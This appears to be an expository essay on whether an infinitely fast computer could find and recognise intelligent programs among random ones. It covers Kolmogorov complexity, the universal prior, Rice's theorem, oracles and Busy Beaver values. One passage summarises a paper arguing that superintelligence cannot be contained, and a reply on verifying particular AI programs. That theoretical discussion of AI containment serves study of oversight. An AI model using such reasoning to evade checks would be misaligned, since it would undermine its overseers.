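# Recognising intelligent programs among randomly generated ones, given unlimited computing power

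## The thought experiment and the terms it needs

Recognising intelligent programs among randomly generated ones is a problem on the border between the theory of computation and the philosophy of mind. The thought experiment assumes a computer with unlimited speed and memory. Instead of designing an intelligent program, a programmer could use this computer to run every possible program, or a vast number of random ones. If it is possible for a program to be intelligent, some of these will be. To identify them, the programmer needs an exact definition of intelligence and a way to check for it from outside the program.

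Hal Finney (1996) posed an early version of the problem in *Infinitely fast computer*, a post to the Extropians mailing list, whose readers were interested in nanotechnology, artificial intelligence and other far-off technology. A genie gives you a computer that you can program in C or Lisp, but it has infinite memory and instantly finishes any program that would ever finish. Finney asked how hard it would be for a typical programmer to produce a program that passes the Turing test, or one that is superintelligent. He also asked where you would start and what research you would have to do first. He expected nanotechnology to bring extremely fast parallel computers and wanted to know how much of the difficulty of AI would remain. Lyle Burkhead (1996) explained the Turing test for newcomers to the list in *the Turing test*. A judge converses with an unseen correspondent through a terminal and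 can ask anything, and the program passes if the judge takes it for a human.

The replies were mostly optimistic. William Kitchen (1996), in *Re: Infinitely fast computer*, guessed that an occasional programmer would need weeks to create superintelligence, a professional days, and a wizard possibly hours. Kitchen would write a population of competing programs that evolves by itself, however inefficiently, rather than write the intelligent program directly. The population must not stagnate permanently at some level of development, and it must progress more than it degenerates. If one starting population failed, the programmer would use clues from the failure to modify it and try again. John K. Clark (1996), in the same thread, preferred to copy the Earth by simulating an atom, then a molecule, then an ocean. Because nobody knows exactly which initial conditions life needs, he would run all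 of them. Most of these histories may never lead to intelligence, but at least one does, and Clark was confident that "our computer will find it with no trouble".

Robin Hanson (1996) questioned this step in his reply to Kitchen. If a simulation contained some really smart creatures, he asked, how could you tell where they were, how would you harness them if you found them, and how would you know which simulations would create them? Kitchen's two conditions already assume an answer, since a programmer must be able to measure a population's level of development to know whether it has stagnated. Two days later, Felix Ungman (1996) announced a mock contest on the list, with an infinitely fast computer as the prize for a program of human intelligence or better. The contest has the same gap, since Ungman named no way to judge the entries.

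A year later the philosopher Nick Bostrom offered the list the hypothesis that less than a week of teaching would enable a person of normal intelligence who knows the basics of programming to make an arbitrarily powerful computer superintelligent. He reasoned that a universal intelligence algorithm might be very simple. Finney (1997), in *Re: Genius dogs*, was more sceptical and tried to think through a plan. It used Tierra, Thomas Ray's artificial-life program, in which small programs interact and reproduce. Small organisms would normally have the advantage, and the computer would stop when the average organism had become large, in the hope that a large organism could only spread by doing something smart. Size stands in for intelligence because a computer can measure it. Finney expected a monstrously complex mess that would take years of study. It might contain human-level minds communicating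 in program fragments, while the observer "can't even see object boundaries". He compared this to looking at the Fourier transform of our world, which describes a scene as a sum of waves and preserves all the information but none of the visible outlines. Alternatively, Tierra might be too simple a world to evolve intelligence at all. An observer looking at the mess would have trouble telling these two outcomes apart.

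Stephen de Vries (2002) suggested a partial remedy in a message dated that year, although its place in the archive fits the 1996 thread. He proposed giving evolving programs feedback from the real world so that they first reach the point where humans are now and only then go further, because otherwise we would not understand them. That would probably help, but it makes recognition easier by restricting the search to minds that resemble ours.

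There was also some doubt about what the genie's computer is. Bostrom (1997), in *Re: Genius dogs*, noted that it would solve the halting problem (whether a given program ever stops) if it were connected to an ordinary PC. Gregory Sullivan (1997) answered that "infinitely fast computer" could mean several different machines. Finney replied that no such computer exists, and that the point was how hard it is "logically" to come up with a method for creating intelligence.

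### Generating, recognising, using

Finney's question involves three tasks: generating an intelligent program, recognising it, and using it. Computing power seems to help most with generation. Clark cited an estimate by the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler that about $10^{38}$ machine instructions would simulate every brain that existed from the Cambrian explosion until humans appeared, and put this at two years' work for a factory-sized nanocomputer. These figures are speculative, and an infinitely fast computer makes them irrelevant. Nobody on the list had a comparable figure for finding the clever animals in the output.

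In practice, too, one of these tasks can be done without another. Clark's simulation would generate intelligence that nobody has recognised. An observer who located Finney's creatures inside Tierra might be unable to talk to them, let alone get them to do any work. Someone can also use a program without knowing whether it is intelligent, as a November 2020 discussion on the forum LessWrong illustrates. In *what could one do with truly unlimited computational power*, a laptop arrives on a doorstep and runs at any finite speed its owner chooses. One commenter bet on superhuman AI within a day. Asked what the "win condition" for the search would be, the commenter proposed to take all programs shorter than some length $X$, run each on the given inputs for time $Y$, and keep the one whose outputs come closest to the known correct ones. This procedure is well defined and would find good models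 of many things, but it only works if you already have the correct answers. The commenter conceded that it covers only classification and modelling, and that for a program that acts in the world, the win condition depends on what you want done.

Recognition is the subject from here on. Generation and use come in where they bear on it.

### Programs, lengths and probabilities

A *program* is a finite string of bits that a fixed machine can run. For a machine that runs Python, the text `print(7)` is a program. It has eight characters of eight bits each, so it is 64 bits long.

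The same bits may do something else, or nothing, on another machine, so we have to fix a *reference machine*, the machine or programming language in which programs are written and their lengths measured. Theorists choose a universal Turing machine, which can imitate any other computer if its input begins with a suitable description of that computer. For example, a Python machine can run Lisp programs if you put a Lisp interpreter written in Python in front of them. If the interpreter is 100,000 bits long, every Lisp program has a Python equivalent at most 100,000 bits longer. Theorists often ignore this extra length because it doesn't grow with the program, but it can be far greater than the length of a short program.

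*Enumeration by length* lists all bit strings, shortest first, with strings of equal length in numerical order: the empty string, 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and so on. A string's place in the list is the binary number formed by putting a 1 in front of it. For example, 01 becomes 101, which is five, so 01 is the fifth entry. Every program therefore has a finite place, and a search that works through the list will eventually reach any given program. There are $2^{n+1}-1$ strings of at most $n$ bits, so the search can take a long time on any computer other than Finney's.

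To assign probabilities to programs, we need a *prefix-free code*, in which no program is the beginning of another. We give each program $p$ of length $|p|$ the weight $2^{-|p|}$, the chance of producing it with $|p|$ fair coin flips. If every string were a program, the $2^n$ strings of each length $n$ would contribute a total of 1, and the sum over all lengths would be infinite. For any prefix-free set, the sum is at most 1 (this is Kraft's inequality). For example, the set 0, 10, 110, 111 is prefix-free, and its weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to exactly 1. A machine reading 0110100 can split it only as 0, 110, 10, 0, so the programs need no commas between them. We can make any collection of strings prefix-free by putting in front of each string as many ones as it has bits, followed by a zero, so 101 becomes 1110101. This roughly doubles the length, and more efficient codes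 add much less.

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object $x$ is the length of the shortest program that produces it on the reference machine $U$:

$$K(x) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p) = x\,\}.$$

A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have low complexity because a one-line program can print them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because there are too few short programs for most strings to have one. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

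Complexity in this sense can stay low in Kitchen's evolving population even as the organisms seem to grow more and more intricate. The essay *Complexity and Intelligence* considers a program that runs a tournament among artificial organisms for a fixed number of generations and prints the winner. Even after a trillion years, the winner's Kolmogorov complexity is no greater than the length of that program, because the program is itself a description of the winner. (If someone made a few million random changes from outside, the complexity would rise sharply, since a description would have to list them.) So an intelligent program that is enormous when written out might still have a short description, and a search by length could reach that description early. This wouldn't help with recognising the program, though, because the tournament's code includes the criterion of competition, which somebody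 has to write.

The *universal prior* combines these pieces. Feed coin flips to the reference machine as its program, and ask how likely it is that the output begins with some given data $x$:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-|p|},$$

where each $p$ counts only up to the bit at which the machine has enough to print $x$, so that no $p$ in the sum is the beginning of another. Say the data are 010101, and pretend that only two programs have an output that starts this way: one of 8 bits that alternates for ever, and one of 14 bits that prints 010101 and then nothing but ones. The first has 64 times the weight of the second, and the chance that the next digit is 0 comes to 64/65, or about 98.5 per cent. In reality infinitely many programs contribute, but short ones still carry most of the weight. Prediction by this rule is Solomonoff induction.

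### Acting in an environment

The programs described so far only print output. On most accounts, intelligence shows in how a system responds to what happens to it, and the standard model for this is a loop. At each step, a program outputs an action $a_t$, and an *environment*, which is another process, returns an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$, a number that measures success. The program's *policy* is the rule that maps the whole history so far, $a_1 o_1 r_1 \ldots a_t o_t r_t$, to the next action.

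Suppose an environment hides a coin under the left or the right cup, always the same one, and gives one point for each correct guess. Policy A guesses left first, then repeats a correct guess and switches after a wrong one. Policy B always guesses left. Over ten rounds, A earns ten points if the coin is on the left and nine if it is on the right, while B earns ten or zero. We could not tell the policies apart from the left-hand environment alone, but averaged over both environments, A scores 9.5 and B scores 5. Universal intelligence, the score proposed by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, extends this sort of average to all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones.

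The loop requires someone to have marked which bits are actions and which are observations. Convention settles this for a program written as a policy, but nobody has marked the bits for the creatures in Finney's Tierra.

### Why the definition has to work without a judge

The search needs a definition of intelligence, partly because there are too many programs for people to judge. People recognise intelligence when they meet it, and the Turing test relies on this. But there are about $2.5 \times 10^{30}$ strings of up to 100 bits, and 100 bits is less than thirteen characters of text. The genie's computer runs all the programs among them in no time, while a judge who spent one second on each would need some six trillion times the present age of the universe.

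The test has other defects as a filter. Its only results are pass and fail, so it cannot rank two programs that both fail. A search that improves its candidates step by step needs that ranking. The test also depends on conversation in a human language, so Finney's creatures, which communicate in program fragments, would fail it however clever they were.

A definition for this purpose must therefore be something a programmer could write into the search itself. *unbounded analysis*, an article on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical work on AI safety, explains why such a definition is worth asking for even if nobody could ever run the search. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no arrangement of wheels and gears could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the one before. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how to play perfect chess by searching the tree of all legal moves,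 which is finite because a game is drawn after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. His method was useless in practice, and 47 years passed before Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, but Shannon, unlike Poe, knew what the task consisted of. The article then describes a hypothetical programmer who builds a chess program around the "ideal goodness" of a move, using random numbers in place of the function that computes it. When it is time to write that function, the programmer finds that there is nothing to write.

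A search for intelligent programs could easily go the same way. Listing the programs takes a few lines of code, and so does running them. The next line has to test whether a program is intelligent, but intelligence has no equivalent of the chess rules that define a win.

In principle, a simulated person inside the machine could conduct all the interviews at infinite speed. This would remove the delay, but not the bias towards minds that can chat. It would also require a description of a working human brain, which computing power does not supply. A participant in the LessWrong discussion made the general point, with some hedging, that to simulate a complex system you must already have at least as much information as its Kolmogorov complexity. An enumeration of all programs will include a simulation of a good judge somewhere, but picking out that program is the same recognition problem.

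## What counts as a random program, and how rare intelligent ones are

"A random program" has no definite meaning until someone assigns a probability to each program. By choosing those probabilities, you can make intelligent programs almost as common or as rare as you like. Suppose you already have one intelligent program. If you toss a coin, run that program on heads, and run another from the list of all programs on tails, each program you run has at least a 50% chance of being intelligent.

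Any probability distribution over all programs must make some more likely than others, because there are infinitely many programs. The probabilities have to add up to 1, but infinitely many equal probabilities add up to zero if each is zero and to infinity otherwise. Calude and Stay face the same problem with running times in *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*, since there is no uniform distribution over the whole numbers either.

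Mathematicians have a substitute called asymptotic density. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, ask what share of machines of a given size have some property, and what this share approaches as the size grows. In the same sense, half of all whole numbers are even. But density depends on the order in which things are listed. If you write two odd numbers for every even one (1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on), every number still appears exactly once, but the density of the even numbers falls to a third.

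### Three ways to draw a program

We could fix a length $n$ and make all $2^n$ strings of that length equally likely. This is a proper distribution, but it leaves out every program of another length, and the results depend on how the machine reads its input. Calude and Stay show this for the share of $n$-bit strings that are halting programs. On a prefix-free machine, the share goes to zero as $n$ grows, because a string that extends a shorter halting program is not a program. On an ordinary universal machine, which takes the whole string as its input, the share stays above a positive constant, because a constant fraction of long strings start with a fixed prefix that makes the machine simulate another machine that always halts.

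Feeding coin flips to a prefix-free machine avoids the choice of $n$. The machine stops reading once it has a complete program, so each program $p$ has probability $2^{-|p|}$, the same weight as in the universal prior. From here on, "random program" means a program drawn from this distribution unless otherwise specified.

A third method draws programs from a typed language, whose rules fix which symbols can follow which and what kind of data each operation accepts. The generator never leaves a bracket open or multiplies a number by a word. This looks like a technicality, but Hamkins and Miasnikov point out how much depends on it. If C++ texts with syntax errors count as programs that do nothing, then almost every program does nothing, because far more texts have errors than not. Excluding them raises the share of intelligent programs without changing what any program does. Say the rules forbid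 half of the characters at each position. A program of 1,000 characters then needs 1,000 fewer coin flips, since each character takes one flip less to choose. In effect, the typed language is another reference machine on which the same programs have shorter codes. (The choice of reference machine affects intelligence scores as well.)

### The arithmetic of rarity

If the shortest intelligent program is $k$ bits long, coin flips produce it with probability $2^{-k}$. For $k = 1{,}000$, the length of 125 characters of text, the probability is about $10^{-301}$. For a program of one megabyte, or eight million bits, it is about $10^{-2{,}408{,}240}$.

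These figures don't get worse if we look at longer strings. Suppose 110 is an intelligent program, so $k = 3$. Among the eight strings of three bits, one is 110. Among the 32 strings of five bits, four begin with 110, and the machine treats all four in the same way because it stops reading after the third bit. In general, $2^{n-k}$ of the $2^n$ strings of length $n$ begin with the shortest intelligent program, which is always a share of $2^{-k}$. The same program keeps coming back with padding. Other intelligent programs can only add to this share. (We have to count strings that begin with a program here. The share of strings that are complete programs of exactly $n$ bits goes to zero, as Calude and Stay found.)

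Could the longer intelligent programs add so much that $2^{-k}$ badly understates the total? There may be an enormous number of them. For a single output, the coding theorem rules this out. As Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues (2012), in *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines*, explain it, an output $s$ that many long programs produce also has a short one. If $m(s)$ is the probability that a random program outputs $s$, then

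$$K(s) = -\log_2 m(s) + O(1),$$

where $O(1)$ is an error that stays below a constant for all $s$.

Intelligent programs need not resemble one another, however, so we need a result about sets. *Sets Have Simple Members* (Epstein and Levin, 2011) proves that the combined probability of a finite set is close to the probability of its simplest member, unless the set contains a lot of information about which programs halt. For example, if there are $2^{100}$ intelligent programs with a probability of at least $2^{-1{,}100}$ each, they add up to at least $2^{-1{,}000}$. The theorem then implies that one of them has a description of at most roughly 1,000 bits, so having many long programs does not raise the total far above the probability of the simplest one.

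The exception could matter for some definitions of intelligence. If a short test that always finishes decides which programs are intelligent, the set of intelligent programs below a given length also has a short description, so it cannot contain much information about halting. Then $2^{-k}$ is roughly the whole share. There is no such guarantee if the definition depends on what programs do in the infinitely long run.

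### The Library of Turing

The computer scientist Thore Husfeldt used numbers of this kind to argue that nobody will find a superintelligent program by searching. In his Swedish essay *Monstret i Turings bibliotek* ("The monster in the Library of Turing"), Husfeldt (2015) imagines a library of every possible text in the programming language Lisp, modelled on Borges's Library of Babel, which contains every possible book of a certain format. Most volumes are gibberish, but Husfeldt accepts that one of them describes a process that answers questions as Einstein would. He also accepts that another describes something much cleverer, because it would be strange if evolution had already reached the best design that logic allows.

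He objects to the idea that a computer searching through random programs would eventually find an intelligent one. A Lisp program that prints "Hello, world!" has 23 characters from an alphabet of 128. A computer that had performed a billion operations a second since the Big Bang would not yet have checked every text of 13 characters.

Häggström (2015), in *The libraries of Babel, Mendel and Turing*, reports this argument for a library of texts with up to $10^{20}$ characters. Using Daniel Dennett's terms, he calls the superintelligent programs "Vast but Vanishing" because there are far more of them than particles in the observable universe, yet they make up a negligible proportion of the library. Häggström replies that the library has structure, because without it nobody could write useful programs and evolution could not have found the human brain by small steps. Husfeldt agrees that evolution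 followed some such path, but he thinks we don't know how to recognise or follow it.

This disagreement loses most of its importance on an infinitely fast computer, which can go through the whole finite library at once, whether or not the library has structure. Husfeldt's argument is about how much computation is needed, and the genie provides an unlimited amount.

The proportion of intelligent programs is still low, but the size of the library has little to do with it. Suppose a closing mark tells the computer to ignore the rest of the volume. An intelligent program of 1,000 characters, including the mark, then appears at the start of one in $128^{1{,}000}$ of the volumes long enough to hold it, or about one in $10^{2{,}107}$. The set is Vanishing because the program is long, and the figure would be the same whether the longest volumes had ten thousand characters or $10^{20}$.

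Unlimited computing power also doesn't increase the share of random programs that are intelligent. Suppose a test passes every intelligent program, and passes a random unintelligent one with probability only $10^{-100}$. No real test is nearly that accurate. If the share of intelligent programs is $10^{-301}$, a random program that passes is still about $10^{201}$ times more likely to be unintelligent than intelligent. A faster computer can test more programs, but it doesn't change this ratio. For most of the programs that pass to be intelligent, the test's false-positive rate must be lower than the share of intelligent programs, which is roughly $2^{-k}$.

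Häggström points out that if the books in the Library of Babel are in alphabetical order, you find one by specifying its first letter, then its second, and so on to the end, by which time you have written the book. In this sense, anyone with a word processor already has the whole library. Likewise, access to all programs doesn't give you an intelligent one until you can identify it.

### What typical programs do

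Most small unintelligent programs are easy to dismiss. In *Computer Runtimes and the Length of Proofs*, Zenil (2012) surveyed every Turing machine with two symbols and up to three states. Such a machine is a table that specifies, for each state and each symbol on the tape, what to write, where to move and which state comes next. Of the 10,000 machines with two states, 6,544 never halt when they start on a blank tape, 2,000 halt at the first step, and none halts after the sixth. Of the 7,529,536 machines with three states, 5,382,624 never halt, and half of the rest halt at the first step. The roughly two million that halt produce only 126 different outputs, none longer than six digits.

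Soler-Toscano and colleagues then studied the roughly 27 trillion five-state machines. They used symmetries to avoid running them all, and ran the rest for at most 500 steps each. This limit is more than four times the longest run of any four-state machine that halts, which is 107 steps, and they considered it long enough to capture how five-state machines behave. However, the five-state machine that runs longest before halting, the Busy Beaver, takes 47,176,870 steps.

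In *Computing A Glimpse of Randomness*, Calude, Dinneen and Shu determined whether each program of up to 84 bits halts on a different machine. They ran each candidate for up to 100 instructions and proved that the ones still running would never halt. At seven bits per character, 84 bits are twelve characters, which is about as far as Husfeldt's computer would have got since the Big Bang. They could do this because they extended only strings that could still be the beginning of a program, and so skipped most of the strings that weren't programs. This supports Häggström's point about structure, at least for very short programs.

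Calude and Stay give a general reason why late halting is rare. If an $N$-bit program halts, the program plus a step counter describes its halting time, so that time has a description only slightly longer than $N$ bits. But a typical number around $2^{2N}$ takes about $2N$ bits to describe. Beyond roughly that point, a program can stop only at the unusual times that have short descriptions, and these become an ever smaller fraction of all times. The threshold is still very large, at least $2^{201}$ steps for a 100-bit program.

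They also prove that one can compute a waiting time after which the probability that a program still halts is as small as you like. This result is weaker than it sounds, because it presupposes a computable probability distribution over running times, and any such distribution makes very long times improbable from the start. In their toy example of eight three-bit programs, six are still running after step 5 and four of those six halt later, so the fact that a program hasn't halted yet is not always good evidence that it will run for ever. The waiting time also depends on the machine, because a universal machine can simulate others as slowly as its designer likes.

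What a typical program does can depend on a detail of the hardware. Hamkins and Miasnikov consider machines whose tape has a left end, where the head starts. A machine with very many states rarely returns to an earlier state in its first steps, so its head moves left and right as if at random. A random walk eventually steps past the left end with probability 1. As the number of states grows, the proportion of machines that fall off the tape before they halt or repeat a state approaches 100 per cent. The proof fails if the tape is infinite in both directions. In *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015) noted that it was still unknown whether an algorithm can decide halting for almost all of those machines.

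All of this may do little to help find intelligent programs. Specifying a five-state machine takes about 45 bits, so the surveys stop far short of the lengths at which anyone expects an intelligent program. Even if all but one in a billion programs are trivial, discarding them only raises the share of intelligent ones from $2^{-1{,}000}$ to about $2^{-970}$. A program that never halts may still be of interest, since an artificial world like Tierra could also run for ever. The surveys also run each program in isolation, so they don't cover soups of random programs that rewrite one another, where self-replicators can arise.

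### How long the shortest intelligent program is

How rare intelligent programs are now depends on $k$, which nobody knows. *How Intelligible is Intelligence?* (Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár, 2010) describes two opposing views. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, said human-level AI would take "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays" and about a third of a Manhattan Project. He meant that intelligence has a compact theory, like relativity, and that the engineering comes after the conceptual breakthroughs. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby compared human intelligence to a Swiss army knife, a collection of special solutions that evolution added one at a time. If McCarthy is right, $k$ may be quite small, but if intelligence can only be a collection of tricks, each trick adds to the program's length.

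Animals provide some evidence about whether intelligence rests on a few simple principles or on many separate tricks. Brain size correlates with intelligence among humans, among rats and across species. This suggests simple principles, because if intelligence were a collection of unrelated tricks, like the numbers in a phone book, a bigger brain would be no use without new tricks to put in it. Complex learning also evolved separately in cephalopods, crows, parrots, elephants and primates, so it may be fairly easy to reach from their flatworm-like common ancestor. But people are good at seeing and finding their way and bad at long mental arithmetic, which suggests that human intelligence is a set of old skills stretched to new uses. Salamon and colleagues conclude that the evidence weakly favours simple principles.

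That seems fair, but the animal evidence begins with creatures that already had nervous systems, which might account for much of the length. Salamon and colleagues mention Hanson's suggestion that nervous systems needed an improbable coincidence to evolve, and that we observe it only because we would not exist without it.

Their question is also about efficient algorithms, whereas a program on the genie's computer can be arbitrarily inefficient, which favours a small $k$. They note that with infinite computing power, a learning algorithm that eventually predicts any data source at least as well as any other computable predictor fits in 100 lines of Python. At 40 characters a line that is 32,000 bits, which gives a probability of about $10^{-9{,}633}$. A reader of Häggström's article reached a similar view by considering mathematics, arguing that because anyone can in principle follow any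 proof, however clever its author, there may be "a rather short program that provides a core" to which one can add the rest. The fact that everyone has a skill doesn't prove that its program is short, but with unlimited power a short program can find any proof that exists by trying all possible proofs in order.

Whether such programs count as intelligent depends on how intelligence is defined, and so does the value of $k$. The 100-line learner starts with no knowledge of English or gravity. The No Free Lunch theorems, which Salamon and colleagues also discuss, show that with finite data a learner only does better than others if its guesses suit the world it is in. If a program has to pass a Turing test as soon as it starts, its text must somehow yield the necessary knowledge, so $k$ may be large, but it may be much smaller if the program can learn first.

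The value of $k$ also limits how short the definition can be. Suppose a programmer writes a test of $t$ bits that always finishes, passes at least one program, and passes only intelligent ones. Now consider a program that goes through all strings in order, applies the test to each, and runs the first one that passes. This program is itself intelligent, if we ignore how long it takes to get started, and it has $t + c$ bits, where $c$ is the length of the code for the search. Since no intelligent program is shorter than $k$ bits,

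$$k \le t + c.$$

So if $k$ is in the millions, every reliable test of this kind is millions of bits long, and the programmer has to write it before the search can begin. A short test might exist if $k$ is small, but the inequality doesn't guarantee one.

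## What unlimited computing power can and cannot decide

Even with an exact definition of intelligence, a programmer may be unable to check which programs meet it. What they can check depends on the computer they use, and "unlimited computing power" can refer to at least three different kinds of machine.

### Three imaginary machines

The weakest form of unlimited computing power is a *fast computer*. You choose a program and a number of steps, however large, and it immediately shows you the program's state after that many steps. An ordinary computer with enough memory would eventually show you the same state, so the fast computer can't settle any question that an ordinary computer would never settle.

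A *halting oracle* can decide whether any given program halts. Steinhart (2007), in *Infinitely Complex Machines*, describes a computer that would serve as one, although he doesn't claim that it could exist. It performs its first step in half a second and each later step in half the time of the one before, so after one second it has completed infinitely many steps. To find out whether a program halts, you can have this computer simulate the program, write a mark if the program stops, and then check for the mark when the second is over. The mark is necessary because an infinite run may have no final state. For example, if a machine keeps writing a 1 and erasing it, its steps don't determine whether the 1 is there at the end.

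The genie's computer in Finney's example falls between these two machines. As Bostrom noted, the computer solves the halting problem if you can conclude from a moment's lack of output that a program will never stop. Below, "fast computer" means the genie's computer when you can't draw that conclusion.

A halting oracle decides only whether ordinary programs halt. A *second-level oracle* is needed to decide whether programs that use the first oracle halt, a third-level one to decide this for programs that use the second, and so on without end.

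Two commenters on LessWrong disagreed in *Open thread, Sep. 26* (2016) because they had different machines in mind. One argued that general AI would be easy with infinite computing resources, since Solomonoff induction is "incomputable" only for finite computers. The other replied that the standard meaning of "computable" already allows unlimited memory and time. Computing an exact Solomonoff probability takes infinitely many instructions, because every program that might print the data counts towards it, and a machine that could complete them all could also solve the halting problem. The first commenter insisted that the calculation is finite because long programs have so little weight that an algorithm can eventually prune them.

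The sum is finite, but short programs also make it hard to compute. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes how to approach the universal prior $M(x)$ from below by running all programs in parallel and adding $2^{-|p|}$ whenever a program $p$ has finished printing $x$. Suppose $x$ is 010101 and one 8-bit program has printed it, so the total is 1/256. A 5-bit program has printed 01 and then nothing for a billion steps. If it ever prints the rest, it will add 1/32, making the total nine times as large. Pruning long programs doesn't settle whether this short one will finish. A fast computer can run it for another trillion steps, but if it still hasn't printed anything more, you still won't know whether it ever will.

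So the critic was right about the fast computer, but the first commenter's claim would hold for a halting oracle. The critic also pointed out that a pruned calculation only approximates Solomonoff induction, and that no particular approximation is guaranteed to lead to intelligent behaviour.

### Rice's theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it halts. Suppose a program $H$ could do this. Then someone could write a program $D$ that runs $H$ on $D$'s own text, then loops for ever if $H$ outputs "halts" and stops if $H$ outputs "never halts". Either way, $H$ is wrong about $D$, however fast the computer is.

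Rice's theorem, published in 1953, extends this to almost every question about what programs do. It applies to any property that some programs have and others lack, and that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. No program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has the property.

To apply this to "this program behaves intelligently", suppose a program $J$ always finishes and always gives the right verdict. Let $e$ be some intelligent program. For any program $p$, we can write a new program $q$ that does two things:

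1. It runs $p$ and ignores any output.
2. If $p$ stops, it runs $e$.

If $p$ halts, $q$ behaves exactly like $e$ from then on, so it is intelligent (ignoring how long it takes to start). If $p$ never halts, $q$ never responds to anything, so it is not intelligent. We could therefore use $J$ to determine whether any program $p$ halts. This would solve the halting problem, so $J$ cannot exist.

For example, $p$ can be a Turing machine with only 25 states that halts exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is false, that is, if some even number greater than two is not the sum of two primes. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) mentions such a machine. With this choice of $p$, $q$ is intelligent exactly if the conjecture, open since 1742, is false. A perfect judge of intelligence would therefore also have to settle questions in number theory that have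 nothing to do with intelligence.

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses the same construction with a harmful action in place of $e$. It concludes that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program on that input would harm people. It then applies Rice's theorem to intelligence and warns that "we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived". It suggests that approximate checks might work, but at best with a small, nonzero error rate.

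The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge replied within weeks. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) objects that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers want to know about particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that some programs are predictable, but their argument assumes that a superintelligent machine can run any program as part of itself. CSER answers that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, and could write its code to be easier to verify.

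This last answer is less useful for random programs, since nobody designed them to be easy to verify. But finding an intelligent program requires much less than $J$. A test that passes at least one program, and only intelligent ones, would be enough, and Rice's theorem doesn't rule it out. For example, a search could accept only programs that come with a proof of their abilities, although Legg showed that any fixed set of axioms can prove a predictor's success only up to some level of complexity.

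### One test and every test

Some undecidable questions are harder than others. Let $\text{Pass}(p,k,t)$ mean that program $p$ has passed test $k$ by step $t$. Anyone can check this by running $p$ for $t$ steps.

The claim that $p$ passes test $k$ at some time has the form "there is a $t$ such that $\text{Pass}(p,k,t)$". If it is true, a fast computer can confirm it by trying larger and larger values of $t$ until the program passes. If it is false, running the program may never show this, since the program might still be working on its answer.

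Now suppose there are infinitely many tests, and test $k$ is to print two primes that are both greater than $k$ and differ by two, such as 11 and 13. The program $p$ simply searches upwards through the numbers. It passes every test exactly if there are infinitely many such pairs, which nobody has proved. This claim has the form

$$\text{for every } k \text{ there is a } t \text{ such that } \text{Pass}(p,k,t).$$

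With a halting oracle, you can find out for any single $k$ whether the search will succeed, so you can check test 1, test 2 and so on. If there is a last pair of primes, you will reach a test that the program fails, which refutes the claim. If there are infinitely many pairs, the program passes every test, but you never finish checking. A particular claim of this kind may have a proof, but no general method based on a halting oracle can confirm all the true ones.

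A second-level oracle can decide whether $p$ passes every test. You write a program that uses the halting oracle to check the tests in order and stops at the first failure. Then you use the second-level oracle to find out whether this program ever stops. If it never stops, $p$ passes every test.

*Infinite Time Turing Machines* describes a single machine that can do the same work. After infinitely many steps, it enters a special limit state and then continues computing. In its first infinite run, it could work on all the tests in parallel and mark each one that $p$ passes. In the second, it would check for an unmarked test. *Supertask Computation* uses the conjecture about pairs of primes as an example and shows that any question about whole numbers built from "for every" and "there is" can be answered in a finite number of such runs.

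Logicians classify claims by how often "for every" and "there is" alternate at the start, and call the resulting levels the *arithmetical hierarchy*. The table shows what each machine can do in general with five claims about a program. "Confirm" means that the machine can establish the claim whenever it is true, and "refute" means that it can rule the claim out whenever it is false.

| Claim about the program | Fast computer | Halting oracle | Second-level oracle |
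|---|---|---|---|
| It passes test $k$ by step $t$ | decide | decide | decide |
| It passes test $k$ at some time | confirm | decide | decide |
| It passes every test by a set deadline | refute | decide | decide |
| It passes every test at some time | neither | refute | decide |
| It passes every test from some point on | neither | neither | confirm |

The last claim would suit a program that has to learn before it does well, because it begins with an extra "there is" for the point at which the learning is complete. A deadline for each test removes a "there is", so a halting oracle can decide whether the program passes them all.

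If a definition of intelligence consists only of such claims, some oracle in the series can decide it.

### How long to wait

On a fast computer, you have to decide how many steps to run each program. It would help to have a rule for calculating a sufficient number from any program's size.

The Busy Beaver function, which the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, shows that there is no such rule. For Turing machines with two symbols and $n$ states, $S(n)$ is the longest time that any of them runs on a blank tape before halting. If you knew $S(n)$, you could decide whether any of these machines halts on a blank tape by running it for that many steps, because a machine still running after that would never halt. Any larger number would also work. A computable rule that always gave a long enough waiting time would therefore solve the halting problem.

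The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. The fifth is 47,176,870. In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after exactly that many steps, but nobody proved until 2024 that no other five-state machine halts later. Running the machines for 47 million steps is easy, but proving that the ones still running will never halt is hard. A computer has verified the proof, which covers 181,385,789 machines. Blanchard and colleagues report that 13 of them needed individual arguments. One of these runs chaotically for more than $5.41 \times 10^{51}$ steps before it settles into an endless loop.

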